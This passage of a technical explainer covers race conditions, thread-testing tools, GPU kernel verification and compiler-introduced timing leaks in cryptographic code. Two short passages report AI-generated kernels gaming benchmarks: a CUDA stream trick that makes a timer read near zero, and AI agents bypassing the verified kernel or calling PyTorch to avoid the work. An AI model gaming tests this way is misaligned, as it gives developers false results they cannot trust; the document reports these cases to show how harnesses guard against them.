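    pthread_mutex_unlock(&lock);
}
```

Locks take time, so a developer may delete the two lock calls. In a single thread, 1,000 calls still raise the counter by 1,000. But `count = count + 1` reads the counter, adds 1 and writes the result back, and another thread can run between the read and the write:

| Step | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | Counter in memory |
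|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 41 | | 41 |
| 2 | | Reads 41 | 41 |
| 3 | Writes 42 | | 42 |
| 4 | | Writes 42 | 42 |

When two payments each read the counter, add one and write it back, the counter can rise by one instead of two. The two reads and two writes can interleave in six ways, and four of them lose an increment. In practice the loss is much rarer than that, because the read and the write are so close together that most calls don't overlap.

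When updates are lost, the count can be far too low. If two threads each make 1,000 calls that add 1 to a counter, it can end at 2 instead of 2,000. Thread 1 reads 0 and pauses while thread 2 makes 999 calls. Thread 1 then writes 1. Thread 2 reads that 1 for its last call and pauses while thread 1 makes its other 999 calls. Thread 2 then writes 2.

Repeating an ordinary test is a slow way to find race conditions, because even two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. If a race shows up in one run out of 10,000, the chance that 1,000 independent runs all pass is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. You would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

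Since two correct runs can differ, the comparison also needs a different rule. For every allowed input x, the new version's possible outcomes must be among the old version's:

outcomes(new, x) ⊆ outcomes(old, x)

Nobody can list every outcome of a large program, so the harness has to check conditions that hold in every correct run. For `record_payment`, the counter must have risen by the number of calls once all the threads have finished. For `total_payments`, each caller must get the total of its own file:

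```python
def run_together(function, files, token):
    start = threading.Barrier(len(files))
    def call(path):
        start.wait()
        return function(path, token, io.StringIO())
    with ThreadPoolExecutor(len(files)) as pool:
        return list(pool.map(call, files))
```

The `Barrier` makes the calls start together. The results should equal the totals the old version gives when it processes the same files one at a time. Every file should have a different total, so that a mix-up between files is visible in the results. Standard Python normally lets a thread run for about 5 milliseconds before switching to another, so short calls may never overlap. Calling `sys.setswitchinterval(0.000001)` first makes Python switch far more often.

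### Deadlocks, changed order and unfinished work

Suppose a bank's program uses one lock for all accounts, and a developer gives each account its own lock so that unrelated transfers can run at the same time. A transfer from A to B locks A and then B, while a transfer from B to A locks B and then A. If two threads run these transfers and each takes its first lock before either takes its second, both wait forever, which programmers call a deadlock. The program can avoid this by always locking the lower-numbered account first. The test harness needs a time limit for each test, since a deadlocked call never returns.

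Adding threads can also change the order of the work. A single worker processes queued payments and refunds in the order they arrive. With four workers, a refund may go through before the payment it refunds. Both versions may end with the same entries, so the list of behaviour to preserve should state which events must stay in order.

A function may also return before its work is done. In PBZIP2, a program that compresses files with several threads, the main thread could free a lock's memory while the thread that writes the file still had to release the lock.

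A program that launches a kernel on a graphics processor normally puts it on a work queue, which Nvidia's CUDA system calls a stream, and continues without waiting. In the timing trick that the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reported, the timer measures only stream A while the kernel puts, say, 5 milliseconds of work on stream B, so the measured time is close to zero. If stream B finishes while the harness is fetching and comparing the output, the output check also passes.

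The harness can prevent this by waiting for every stream on the device before it stops the clock. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) reports that the developers of CUDA-L1, a kernel-generating system, met the same trick and added this step. They also forced any postponed outputs to be calculated before timing.

### How compilers broke threaded code

A program can lose updates even if its source code has every lock it needs. C and C++ originally had no rules for threads, and programmers used a separate library such as Pthreads. Boehm (2005), in *Threads Cannot Be Implemented As a Library*, showed that a compiler that ignores threads can break correct programs. In one of his examples, a loop takes a lock only if the program has started a second thread, which it records in `mt`:

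```c
for (...) {
    if (mt) pthread_mutex_lock(&lock);
    x = x + 1;
    if (mt) pthread_mutex_unlock(&lock);
}
```

If the compiler expects `mt` to be false most of the time, it can save memory accesses by keeping x in a register, r. It then copies r to memory before each library call and reads x again afterwards:

```c
r = x;
for (...) {
    if (mt) { x = r; pthread_mutex_lock(&lock); r = x; }
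    r = r + 1;
    if (mt) { x = r; pthread_mutex_unlock(&lock); r = x; }
}
x = r;
```

Both loops do the same thing when only one thread is running. With two threads, suppose x and r are both 5 just after the loop releases the lock. Another thread takes the lock, changes x to 6 and releases it. The loop's next pass begins by writing its old value, 5, to x before it has the lock, which overwrites the other thread's update. Boehm knew of at least four compilers that had made this kind of change at some point, three of them in production use.

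A compiler could also damage neighbouring data. Suppose a structure has eight one-byte fields, with one lock for field a and another for the remaining seven. When a thread sets those seven, the compiler could make the code faster by writing all eight bytes at once, using a copy of a's old value. If another thread changes a after that copy is made, the combined write undoes the change.

Since 2011, C and C++ have each had a memory model, a set of rules for which values a thread may read from shared memory. The C++ standard's *Multi-threaded executions and data races* defines a data race as two accesses to the same memory location by different threads, where at least one is a write, at least one isn't atomic (indivisible), and neither "happens before" the other. Within a thread, each step happens before those that follow it in program order. Between threads, releasing a lock happens before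 another thread next takes it. Any data race makes the program's behaviour undefined.

The programmer must avoid data races, and the compiler must not add any. The standard generally forbids compilers from adding a write to shared memory that the program wouldn't have modified. *Concurrency memory model compiler consequences* (Boehm, 2007) gives the example of a loop that adds 1 to a shared counter for each positive number in a list. Many compilers copied the counter to a register and wrote it back at the end even if the list had no positive numbers, which the rule forbids. Compilers can often get the same speed legally. In this case, they can count from zero in the register and add the result to the shared counter only if it isn't zero.

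A compiler may generate machine code that reads a shared variable early and discards the value if it isn't needed, because the extra read changes nothing on an ordinary processor. A person or an AI model rewriting C++ source can't safely add the same read, because it can create a data race in the new program.

The rules also make it riskier to remove a lock by hand. If one thread waits in the loop `while (!finished) { }` and another sets `finished` without synchronisation, the compiler may produce code that reads the variable once and loops forever. The program can therefore work in an unoptimised build but hang in the optimised release build.

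For a simple counter, an atomic addition is usually faster than a lock and doesn't lose updates. In Boehm's 2005 tests, four threads searching for prime numbers on a four-processor machine were no faster with ordinary locks than one thread without locks. Lock-free versions were much faster, but one of them was wrong because threads could overwrite each other's changes to neighbouring bits, and it rarely failed in simple tests.

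### Testing compilers against the memory models

Processors have memory models too, because many of them carry out reads and writes in a different order from the program. *Compiler Testing with Relaxed Memory Models* (Geeson and Smith, 2023) presents Téléchat, a tool that checks whether a compiler respects both sets of rules. It simulates a small threaded program under the C/C++ model to find every allowed outcome. It then compiles the program, simulates the machine code under the processor's model and reports any outcome that the source program doesn't allow.

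In one test, x and y both start at zero. A fence is an instruction that limits reordering:

| Thread 0 | Thread 1 |
|---|---|
| Writes 1 to x | Swaps 2 into y, ignoring the old value |
| Fence | Fence |
| Writes 1 to y | Reads x |

If y ends as 2, the swap came after thread 0 wrote to y, so thread 1 must read 1 from x. But the code that LLVM generated for Arm processors allowed thread 1 to read 0. The program never used y's old value, so LLVM discarded it, which also removed the ordering that the fence relied on. A test harness that saves the old value to check it hides the bug, because LLVM then keeps the value.

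According to *Weak Memory Demands Model-based Compiler Testing* (2024), tools that run tests on older hardware also miss the bug. The optimisation relied on the assumption that changes to a thread's own data couldn't cause concurrency bugs.

Geeson and Smith also compiled 167,184 C programs with LLVM and GCC at several optimisation levels, for six types of processor. Running the roughly nine million compiled tests took under ten hours on a 224-core machine. The tests revealed no new compiler bugs, since every unexpected outcome disappeared under a model that allows a reordering the C and C++ standards permit. However, Geeson and Smith reported four LLVM bugs while developing the tool, three of which involved 128-bit atomic operations.

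Arm has tested its own compiler with Téléchat since June 2022. Google's engineers proposed using a faster instruction for some atomic reads, one that permits more reordering. Experts had found no fault in the proposal, but a proof would have taken an estimated three months. Arm's compiler team accepted the change after testing it with Téléchat.

Téléchat depends on correct models, and Geeson and Smith found a mistake in one for an older Arm design. It also handles only small programs, with up to about five threads. Someone testing a whole application can at least run it on Arm as well as x86. x86 processors reorder memory accesses less, so a program with a missing fence can still run correctly on them.

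### What ThreadSanitizer detects

ThreadSanitizer, a feature of Clang and GCC, adds a check to each memory access in a program. It can report the race in the unlocked counter even if no increment is lost in that run.

ThreadSanitizer keeps a clock for each thread. The clock lists, for every thread, the latest step known to come before the current point. When a thread releases a lock, ThreadSanitizer stores a copy of that thread's clock with the lock. The next thread to take the lock merges that copy into its own clock. ThreadSanitizer also records the last few accesses to each piece of memory.

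Suppose thread 1 wrote the counter at its step 8, and thread 2 now writes it. If both used the lock, thread 2's clock records step 8 or later for thread 1, so the writes are in order. Without the lock, the clock records an earlier step, and ThreadSanitizer reports a race and the two lines of code involved.

ThreadSanitizer can miss a race. The test may not run the faulty code, the earlier access may be too old to still be in ThreadSanitizer's records, or one access may be in a library compiled without the checks. Unrelated locks can also hide a race. Suppose thread 1 changes a shared counter without a lock, then takes a lock to write to a log. If thread 2 takes the log's lock next and then changes the counter, the two changes appear to be ordered. ThreadSanitizer can report the race in a run where thread 2 writes to the log first.

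The checks typically make a program 5 to 15 times slower, which changes how its threads overlap. *Race Directed Random Testing of Concurrent Programs* (2008) warns that tracking every memory access can stop a race from occurring.

Some thread faults aren't data races. Suppose a developer wants to hold a lock for less time. The new code reads a balance under the lock, releases the lock during a slow calculation, then takes it again to write the new balance. Every access happens under the lock, so ThreadSanitizer reports nothing, but another thread can change the balance during the calculation and have its update overwritten. The shared list in the faulty `total_payments` has a similar problem. Python makes each addition to the list safe, but two calls can still mix their payments.

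### Stress tests and controlled scheduling

A stress test runs the program many times under heavy load and relies on luck to produce a bad order. Controlled scheduling chooses the order itself. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, describe a scheduler that works like this:

1. Give every thread a random priority.
2. Choose d − 1 random steps of the run. When a thread reaches one of them, lower its priority below all the starting priorities.
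3. At each step, run the thread with the highest priority that isn't waiting for something.

Here d is the bug's depth, the smallest number of ordering conditions that trigger it. The depth is 1 when a thread uses an object before another thread has created it. A lost update has depth 2, because thread 1 must read before thread 2 writes, and thread 2 must write before thread 1 does. The two-lock deadlock also has depth 2.

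For a program with at most n threads and k steps, each run finds a bug of depth d with a probability of at least

1 / (n × kᵈ⁻¹)

The scheduler finds a bug of depth 1 if it gives one particular thread the lowest priority, which has a 1/n chance with n threads. For a bug of depth 2, it must also change a priority at the right one of k steps. With two threads and 1,000 steps, each run has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the bug, so 6,000 runs have about a 95% chance.

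Choosing a thread at random for each step works much worse than giving each thread a random priority. If a bug appears only when thread A finishes 50 steps before thread B starts, a fair coin toss at each step produces that order about once in 10¹⁵ runs, while random priorities produce it in half of all runs.

Burckhardt and colleagues ran six programs with known bugs a million times with each method. The table gives the share of runs that triggered the bug:

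| Program | Depth | Stress test | Random delays | Controlled scheduling | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT | 1 | 6% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| LU | 1 | 7% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| Barnes | 1 | 0.74% | 1.01% | 49.16% | 50% |
| PBZIP2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 70.1% | 0.01% |
| Work-stealing queue | 2 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Dryad | 2 | 0 | 0 | 16.4% | 0.002% |

The result for Barnes was just below the guaranteed minimum because the tool sometimes changed priorities to stop a thread from waiting forever. Most of the depth-2 results were far above the minimum, since there are often several ways to trigger the same bug. The scheduler also found new bugs in Firefox and Internet Explorer.

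The guarantee covers only the inputs the tester supplies, and the test must detect any failure. The scheduler must also be able to switch threads at the right place, which for the unlocked counter is between the read and the write. Because this method runs only one thread at a time, it doesn't show reordering by the processor. A stress test at full speed on real hardware can reveal that reordering, so it is still worth running.

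Reusing a random seed repeats a failing schedule, which helps with debugging, but it doesn't give the old and new versions the same schedule, because they take different steps. The harness should therefore run both versions with many seeds and check each run against the conditions that every correct run must meet.

### How often AI-written parallel code has races

Good figures on testing multithreaded code are scarce. Bantel, Strack and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Performance*, asked ChatGPT-5, Gemini-3 and Qwen-Coder 3 to write parallel C++ programs for four problems, including sorting and matrix multiplication. They found missing synchronisation and races that hadn't yet caused a failure, but they don't report how many programs had them. They judged correctness by comparing outputs, so a program with a hidden race could count as correct. Some programs failed on 24, 48 or 96 cores,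 so it makes sense to test with different numbers of threads, including numbers that aren't powers of two.

Devadiga (2025) reports in *Small Language Models as Compiler Experts* that 82% to 91% of the loops parallelised by models with about a billion parameters were free of races, depending on the prompt. These models are much weaker than the ones most developers use. The rates are also hard to interpret because Devadiga doesn't explain how the tests measured them. The established compiler GCC scored only 94% on the same measure, so some of the reported races may be false alarms.

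AI models can also look for races. Singh, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reasoning World Models for Parallel Code*, trained models to predict ThreadSanitizer's reports from source code. In one of their examples, several threads calculate a sum by adding to the same variable, so some additions can be lost, as with the unlocked counter. On a benchmark of about 200 programs, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at detecting races from 64.3% to 72.8%. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 75.2%. Such predictions may help with unfinished code that can't run yet, but a model that is wrong on about a quarter of programs can't replace ThreadSanitizer.

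### Races in GPU kernels

Threads on a graphics processor run in blocks, and the threads in a block share a small, fast memory. In a simple softmax kernel, each thread writes one exponential to this memory and then adds up all the exponentials. Between these steps, the kernel needs a barrier, where each thread waits until all the others in the block have reached it. Removing the barrier saves time, but a thread may then read a value before another thread has written it.

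Martínez and Sorensen removed such a barrier from a softmax kernel, and the kernel still passed KernelBench's tests. Even a kernel that returns only zeros passes on this task. Nvidia's Racecheck, a tool that looks for races while a kernel runs, flagged the kernel without the barrier. Racecheck checks only the memory shared by the threads in a block, so it misses races in the processor's main memory. It also reported races in Nvidia's own matrix multiplication kernels, but these reports may be false alarms.

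A proof can cover thread schedules that never occur during testing. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, a tool from Stanford, Microsoft Research and Google DeepMind. Volta runs a kernel's threads in turn, using symbols such as x₀ instead of numbers, and records which shared memory locations each thread reads and writes before the next barrier. If two threads use the same location and at least one writes to it, Volta reports a race. If all the threads are stuck, it reports a deadlock.

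Driscoll and colleagues proved that if one schedule has no race or deadlock, every other schedule gives the same formulas. Volta therefore needs only one schedule for each kernel. It then checks whether the old and new kernels' formulas are mathematically equal.

Volta rejected three of seven kernels from a well-known tutorial on fast sums because they relied on groups of 32 threads running in step, which Nvidia's processors no longer guarantee. It also detected known races in five kernels from two open-source projects and confirmed that the developers' fixes had removed them. It proved the correctness of three matrix multiplication kernels written by Claude Code and an AI-written convolution kernel that ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch. No equivalence check took more than three minutes.

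Volta works only if the array sizes, memory addresses and branches are known in advance, and it doesn't support square roots or work that moves between blocks. It also treats numbers as exact. For example, it proves that a softmax without the usual overflow protection is equivalent to one with it, so numerical tests are still necessary.

Martínez and Sorensen had AI agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language that checks for races before it produces CUDA code. A thread needs permission for each memory access. Several threads can have permission to read a value at the same time, but while one has permission to write it, no other thread can read or write it. With human guidance and review, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 produced race-free kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks. An earlier system, ProofWright, had managed this for 74%.

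The agents also proved that each kernel performs the right calculation. For 14 tasks the proof covers the exact floating-point result, while for the other 86 it ignores rounding and gives no bound on the resulting error. Most of the kernels are slower than they could be. All the proofs hold only if Kuiper's verifier, its translation to CUDA and Nvidia's compiler are correct.

Some of the agents' early solutions avoided the work by calling PyTorch or bypassing the verified kernel, so Martínez and Sorensen had to forbid this explicitly. A verifier can't detect a specification that describes the wrong calculation or leaves out part of the right one, so a person still had to review every solution.

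## How compilers break constant-time code

Two correct runs of a threaded program may differ, but when code handles secrets, runs with different keys must look the same to anyone who can time them. An optimisation can break this rule without changing the program's results, and compilers sometimes do this without warning.

### How running time reveals a key

The version of `total_payments` that compares tokens with `==` can stop at the first wrong character, so a guess that starts correctly may take slightly longer to reject. If the token has 16 characters, each with 64 possible values, trying every token could take 64¹⁶ guesses, or about 8 × 10²⁸. An attacker who can tell how far each comparison got needs at most 64 guesses per character, or 1,024 in total. The time difference is tiny, so the attacker may have to time each guess thousands of times, but that is still only a few million calls.

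Keys can leak in a similar way. *Constant-Time Code* (Pornin, 2025) gives the example of calculating gˣ mod p with a secret x, a step in a common method for two computers to agree on a key. The program goes through the binary digits of x from left to right, squaring the running result for each digit and also multiplying by g if the digit is 1. For x = 13, which is 1101 in binary, the running result goes from g to g³, g⁶ and g¹³. The third step takes less time than the others because its digit is 0, so the program skips the multiplication by g. An attacker who can time each step can work out x, and even the total time reveals the number of 1s.

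The attacker doesn't have to be near the machine. Pornin points out that one virtual machine in a data centre may be able to time another on the same server.

### Three rules and a bit mask

Constant-time code may take longer on some runs than on others, as long as the difference doesn't depend on a secret. Programmers follow three rules to achieve this:

1. No branch may depend on a secret. The two sides can take different times, and the processor's branch predictor, which guesses the outcome of branches, retains traces of which side ran.
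2. No memory address may depend on a secret. Recently used data loads faster because it is still in the processor's cache, so another program on the machine can sometimes work out which addresses the code has read.
3. No instruction whose duration varies with its operands may work on a secret. Integer division is the usual example.

Simpler instructions can break the third rule too. Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz found in *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* (2025) that a shift instruction in OpenSSL's RC5 cipher code takes different times for different operands on an Intel i9-12900K.

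To follow the first rule when calculating gˣ, the program can work out both possible results at every step and then pick one. Picking with an `if` would bring the branch back, so programmers use a bit mask:

```c
uint32_t choose(uint32_t bit, uint32_t a, uint32_t b)
{
    uint32_t mask = -bit;               /* bit is 0 or 1 */
    return (a & mask) | (b & ~mask);
}
```

If `bit` is 1, the mask is 32 ones, so `a & mask` is a, `b & ~mask` is zero, and the function returns a. If `bit` is 0, the mask is all zeros and the function returns b. The processor should run the same instructions in both cases. A mask can also protect a table lookup with a secret index. The program reads every entry and masks out all but the one it needs, so a 16-entry table takes 16 reads.

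### How Clang undid the mask in Kyber

Kyber is an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and its standardised form is called ML-KEM. One computer encrypts a random 256-bit message, the other decrypts it, and both derive a shared key from it. The function `poly_frommsg` converts each bit of the message into a number, 1665 for a one and 0 for a zero. Written as a single loop, its core in the reference code worked like this:

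```c
for (n = 0; n < 256; n++) {
    bit = (msg[n / 8] >> (n % 8)) & 1;
    mask = -bit;                    /* all ones or all zeros */
    r[n] = mask & 1665;
}
```

This source code follows all three rules. With the option `-Os`, which asks for a small program, Clang 18 compiles the reference code as if each pass of the loop were:

```c
    value = 0;
    if ((msg[n / 8] >> (n % 8)) & 1)
        value = 1665;
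    r[n] = value;
```

For comparison, PQShield, a company that makes quantum-resistant encryption software, compiled a version with an ordinary `if` instead of the mask and got the same machine code for this part.

Trail of Bits' *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support* describes how LLVM gets from a mask to a branch:

1. The value of `bit` can only be 0 or 1, so the mask is all zeros or all ones.
2. The result can therefore take only two values. LLVM replaces the mask arithmetic with a `select`, an instruction in its internal language that picks one of two values according to a condition.
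3. For x86 processors, LLVM turns the `select` into a conditional move (`cmov`), which copies a value only if the condition holds. It takes the same time either way, so the code is still constant-time.
4. A later pass replaces the conditional move with a branch if it estimates that a branch would be faster.

*Fun with flags* (Geimer and Maurice, 2025) traced the leak in `poly_frommsg` to the last of these steps. A branch can be faster than a conditional move because the processor predicts the outcome and carries on, whereas a conditional move has to wait for its inputs. But the processor can't reliably predict the bits of a random message, so about half its predictions will be wrong.

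In *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* (2024), Antoon Purnal of PQShield used the leak to recover a complete ML-KEM 512 secret key in less than ten minutes on a laptop. He measured only how long each complete decryption took, although a decryption takes more than 100,000 processor cycles and calls `poly_frommsg` just once. The attacker sends specially made ciphertexts and times the replies to check guesses about the decrypted messages, which gradually reveals the key.

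Purnal's attack ran on the same machine as the victim, so it doesn't show that the leak is usable over a network, where delays vary much more. The attack also depended on compiler settings. Purnal found the branch with Clang 15 to 18 on x86 processors, using `-Os`, `-O1`, or either `-O2` or `-O3` with vectorisation (which makes a loop process several items at once) switched off. With plain `-O2` or `-O3`, the compiled program contained both a loop with the branch and a vectorised loop without it, and it seemed to run the vectorised one. Programs built with these common settings were therefore probably safe, but only because of an optimisation unrelated to security.

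Other libraries had copied the reference code, including liboqs, which fixed the leak in version 0.10.1, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-36405*. The Kyber team moved the selection into a separate file so that Clang could no longer detect that the condition was a single bit. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein replied to Purnal's report by asking whether link-time optimisation would still let Clang detect this.

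### Why a correct compiler may do this

For every message, the compiled `poly_frommsg` stores the right 256 numbers. The fault appears only when someone compares how it processes two different messages. Suppose two messages begin with the bits 1, 0 and 1, 1:

| First two bits | Steps in the source code | Steps in Clang's machine code |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Mask, store, mask, store | Test, load 1665, store, test, store |
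| 1, 1 | Mask, store, mask, store | Test, load 1665, store, test, load 1665, store |

A test or proof that the compiler is correct compares the source code with the machine code within each row, and the stored numbers agree. A constant-time check compares the two rows within one column, and the machine code fails it even though the source code passes.

To preserve constant-time behaviour, a compiler has to do more than keep the results the same. Let trace(P, x, k) be the list of branches taken and addresses used when program P runs on public input x with secret k. It must be possible to work out the trace of the compiled program C from the trace of the source S and the public input, without knowing the secret:

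trace(C, x, k) = F(x, trace(S, x, k))

An optimisation preserves constant-time behaviour if any two secrets that give the same source trace also give the same compiled trace. Unrolling a loop that runs a fixed number of times meets this condition, because it only removes branches whose outcomes were the same for every secret. Turning a mask into a branch doesn't meet it, because the compiled trace then depends on the message bit, which was part of the source program's data but never affected its trace.

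Geimer and Maurice mention an extended version of the CompCert compiler that is proven to preserve constant-time code, but note that few projects use such compilers because they support fewer processors and produce slower programs.

### How often it happens

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) looked for such leaks in eight cryptographic libraries. They built the libraries for six processor architectures, using GCC versions 5 to 13 and LLVM versions 5 to 18 with up to seven optimisation levels, which produced 6,608 different binaries (compiled programs). Most binaries contained several algorithms. Each experiment tested one algorithm in one binary, for a total of 44,604 experiments.

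In each experiment, the researchers ran the compiled code eight times in an emulator and recorded its branches and memory addresses. They changed only the secret key between runs, keeping even the random numbers the same, so any difference between the traces had to come from the key. They removed leaks that were already in the source code, such as those from ciphers that use lookup tables.

Of the 5,716 binaries that compiled, 429 (7.5%) had at least one key-dependent branch, and 368 (6.4%) had at least one key-dependent memory address. Some had both, so the share with any leak was between 7.5% and 13.9%. Schneider and colleagues also counted 13,341 individual leaks, but that figure is less useful because the same fault often appeared many times in one program.

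Leaks were more common on MIPS, RISC-V and 32-bit x86 processors than on 64-bit x86 and both types of Arm processor. RISC-V had more affected binaries than 64-bit x86, even though it was tested in fewer than half as many experiments. Schneider and colleagues think library developers check their code more carefully on the popular processors.

Newer compilers tended to introduce more leaks than older ones. The number jumped in LLVM 12, which began to simplify masks more aggressively. Both compilers introduced leaks, and leaks appeared at every optimisation level, though there were fewer with optimisation off.

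The faults that the researchers examined by hand show how much depends on the combination of compiler and processor. Each of these occurred at some or all optimisation levels:

| Library and operation | Examples of affected builds | What the compiler did |
|---|---|---|
| HACL*, choosing between two numbers | LLVM 13 and 14 on RISC-V, LLVM 14 and 15 on 32-bit Arm | Added branches on RISC-V; on Arm, calculated the chosen number's address and read only that number |
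| BearSSL, modular exponentiation | LLVM 13 to 15 on 64-bit x86 | Calculated the chosen number's address and read only that number |
| BoringSSL, adding points on an elliptic curve | LLVM 14 and 15 on 32-bit x86, 32-bit Arm and MIPS | Split one combined condition into two branches |
| Botan, adding 128-bit numbers | GCC 7 to 11 on 32-bit x86 | Skipped adding the carry when it was zero |

HACL* is the most striking case because its developers have formally verified that the source code has no branches or memory addresses that depend on secrets. The proof doesn't cover what an ordinary compiler does to that code. The developers recommend a verified compiler such as CompCert, but many people build the library with GCC or Clang.

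Some of the added branches may not save time. Botan's code for AES-GCM, a common encryption method, uses an exclusive-or, which is one of a processor's fastest operations. When compiling for RISC-V, LLVM 15 added a branch to skip the exclusive-or when it would have no effect, but Schneider and colleagues expect the branch to make the code slower. Skipping a division saves more time, and in a small test program they got LLVM to add a branch that does this on 64-bit x86 too.

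The study found no compiler-introduced leaks in OpenSSL, wolfSSL or Mbed TLS, but that doesn't mean they are safer than the other libraries. All the leaks in HACL*, BearSSL and BoringSSL were in RSA or algorithms based on the elliptic curve P-256. OpenSSL, wolfSSL and Mbed TLS protect those algorithms by mixing random numbers into the calculation, and the study excluded code that does this.

Eight runs are enough to find common leaks but not rare ones. If a branch depends on one random bit of the key, the chance that all eight keys have the same value for that bit is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.8%, so the test nearly always detects the leak. If the program takes the branch for only one key in 1,000, the test detects the leak only about 0.8% of the time. The researchers also didn't look for instructions whose running time varies or for leaks in the C library, and about 15% of the experiments failed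 to finish.

However, they didn't test whether an attacker could exploit any of the leaks. The percentages also give an unusual build, such as BoringSSL for MIPS with an old GCC, the same weight as one that millions of people use. The 7.5% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much software in use is vulnerable.

### How optimisation passes combine

Schneider and colleagues blamed many of the leaks on InstCombine, the LLVM pass that turns masks into `select` instructions. Geimer and Maurice showed that InstCombine alone doesn't cause a leak, because the code remains constant-time until a later pass turns the `select` into a branch. They compiled the same code for 64-bit x86 with an old and a new version of each compiler (LLVM 12 and 18, GCC 9 and 13) and ran each program with 16 random secrets. Any leak in a program compiled from constant-time source code had to come from the compiler.

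One leak was in BearSSL's RSA code, which speeds up the calculation of gˣ by handling several digits of x at once. It stores powers of g in a table and uses the next few digits, `bits`, to choose an entry. Slightly simplified, the lookup works like this:

```c
for (u = 1; u < entries; u++) {
    mask = -EQ(u, bits);            /* all ones for the wanted entry */
    for (v = 1; v < words; v++)
        t2[v] |= mask & base[v];
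    base += words;
}
```

The source reads every entry, so its memory accesses don't reveal `bits`. InstCombine replaces the mask with a `select`, and then any of three optimisations can add a branch:

- **Loop unswitching** moves a condition out of a loop if it stays the same throughout. Here the choice depends on u but not on v, so LLVM tests it once before the inner loop and skips that loop for every unwanted entry.
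- **Vectorisation** applies if unswitching is off. LLVM processes four words at a time, but x86 has no conditional move for such groups, so LLVM uses a branch.
- **Conversion of conditional moves** applies if both of the others are off. LLVM first produces a conditional move and then replaces it with a branch, which can save a read from memory.

After loop unswitching, the program is equivalent to:

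```c
for (u = 1; u < entries; u++) {
    if (u == bits)
        for (v = 1; v < words; v++)
            t2[v] |= base[v];
    base += words;
}
```

This loop copies one entry whenever `bits` is 1 or more, so the total time hardly changes. But an attacker who can monitor the cache may be able to tell which entry the program read, and so learn part of the key. A test that measured only total time could easily miss this leak.

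BearSSL's code for ECDSA, a signature method, has a very similar loop, but the same passes affect it differently. With unswitching off, LLVM unrolls the inner loop and then vectorises the result, which turns the `select` back into mask arithmetic and makes the code constant-time again. If the developer also switches off unrolling, the leak returns. Developers could not predict this from the source code, and switching off a suspicious optimisation can bring back a leak.

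GCC caused fewer problems in these tests. It rarely simplifies mask arithmetic into a choice between two values, so most masks survive. The leaks that GCC added were all in small test programs that contain an explicit choice, such as C's `a ? b : c`. GCC represents such a choice as a branch internally and usually converts it into code without a branch, but other passes can prevent this. Suppose a program tests whether a secret number is below 10 and then whether it is above 12. A number below 10 can't pass the second test, so GCC may jump past it, and the conversion no longer works. GCC's better result applies only to 64-bit x86, the one architecture that Geimer and Maurice tested, and Botan's leaking addition came from GCC on other processors.

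LLVM 18 added leaks that LLVM 12 did not, in BearSSL's RSA and ECDSA code and in `poly_frommsg`. This supports the trend in *Breaking Bad*, although Geimer and Maurice stress that the newer version added only a few leaks in total. The trend predates both studies. Simon and colleagues wrote a selection function in four ways and compiled each version for an old 32-bit x86 processor, once as part of its caller and once as part of a library. At `-O2`, Clang 3.0 added a branch in three of the eight cases, and Clang 3.3 and 3.9 each added one in six.

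### Where a third study agrees and differs

Gerlach and colleagues tested six widely used compilers on x86 and found violations of the constant-time rules in 1,845 of 12,917 test cases (14%). This figure includes leaks that were already in the source code. For example, every library's code for the Aria and Camellia ciphers uses lookup tables with secret indexes. The 14% is therefore not comparable with the 7.5% in *Breaking Bad*.

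Their tests of small building blocks show the compiler's effect more clearly. Compilation turned 33% of the samples that looked constant-time into leaky machine code, and 56% of the leaky samples into constant-time machine code. These percentages come from only 24 snippets. Across all their tests, compilers based on LLVM had slightly more violations at higher optimisation levels, whereas GCC had slightly more at lower ones. The GCC result differs from *Breaking Bad*, where both compilers introduced fewer leaks with optimisation off.

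Gerlach and colleagues tested ciphers, hash functions and text encoding in BearSSL and libsodium, and found evidence that this code is constant-time. Their result is compatible with *Breaking Bad*, because the leaks that Schneider and colleagues found in BearSSL were in RSA and elliptic-curve code.

They also found a leak caused by a build option. OpenSSL normally uses assembly code for AES, the most common cipher, but building it with the `no-asm` option makes it use C code with secret-dependent table lookups. Several projects used this option, including the web server nginx. OpenSSL's developers replied that those projects were responsible for the choice, while the developers of the cryptocurrency Monero stopped using the option.

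### Who should prevent the leaks

Compiler developers judge an optimisation by whether it makes programs faster. In a mailing-list exchange with Zarzycki (2019), Chandler Carruth, an LLVM developer, explained that LLVM replaces many conditional moves on x86 with branches because branches are often faster, even when the processor predicts them badly. People who complained were asked to send in real benchmarks that the choice slowed down. Anyone who needed a particular instruction could use inline assembly, which is processor instructions written inside a C program.

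The remark about inline assembly came up in a discussion of speed, although Geimer and Maurice quote it as the compiler developers' answer to requests for constant-time support. Chandler Carruth did give similar advice about secrets in *Side-channel resistant values* (2019). He recommended copying OpenSSL and BoringSSL, which rely mostly on assembly and keep checking the instructions that the compiler produces, and said that their C code wasn't reliable by itself.

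Pornin, who wrote BearSSL, agrees that the compiler is doing its job. One BearSSL function replaces one array with another if a secret number isn't zero, using a mask to hide the condition. This worked when Pornin wrote the library around 2015, but Clang 18 turns the loop into a test for zero and a call to `memcpy`. Pornin then found a version that Clang 18 doesn't simplify. It reduces the secret to a number from 0 to 3 and raises that to the fourth power modulo 5, which gives 0 for zero and 1 for anything else. Pornin expects this version to fail eventually too, because a future compiler could try all four values.

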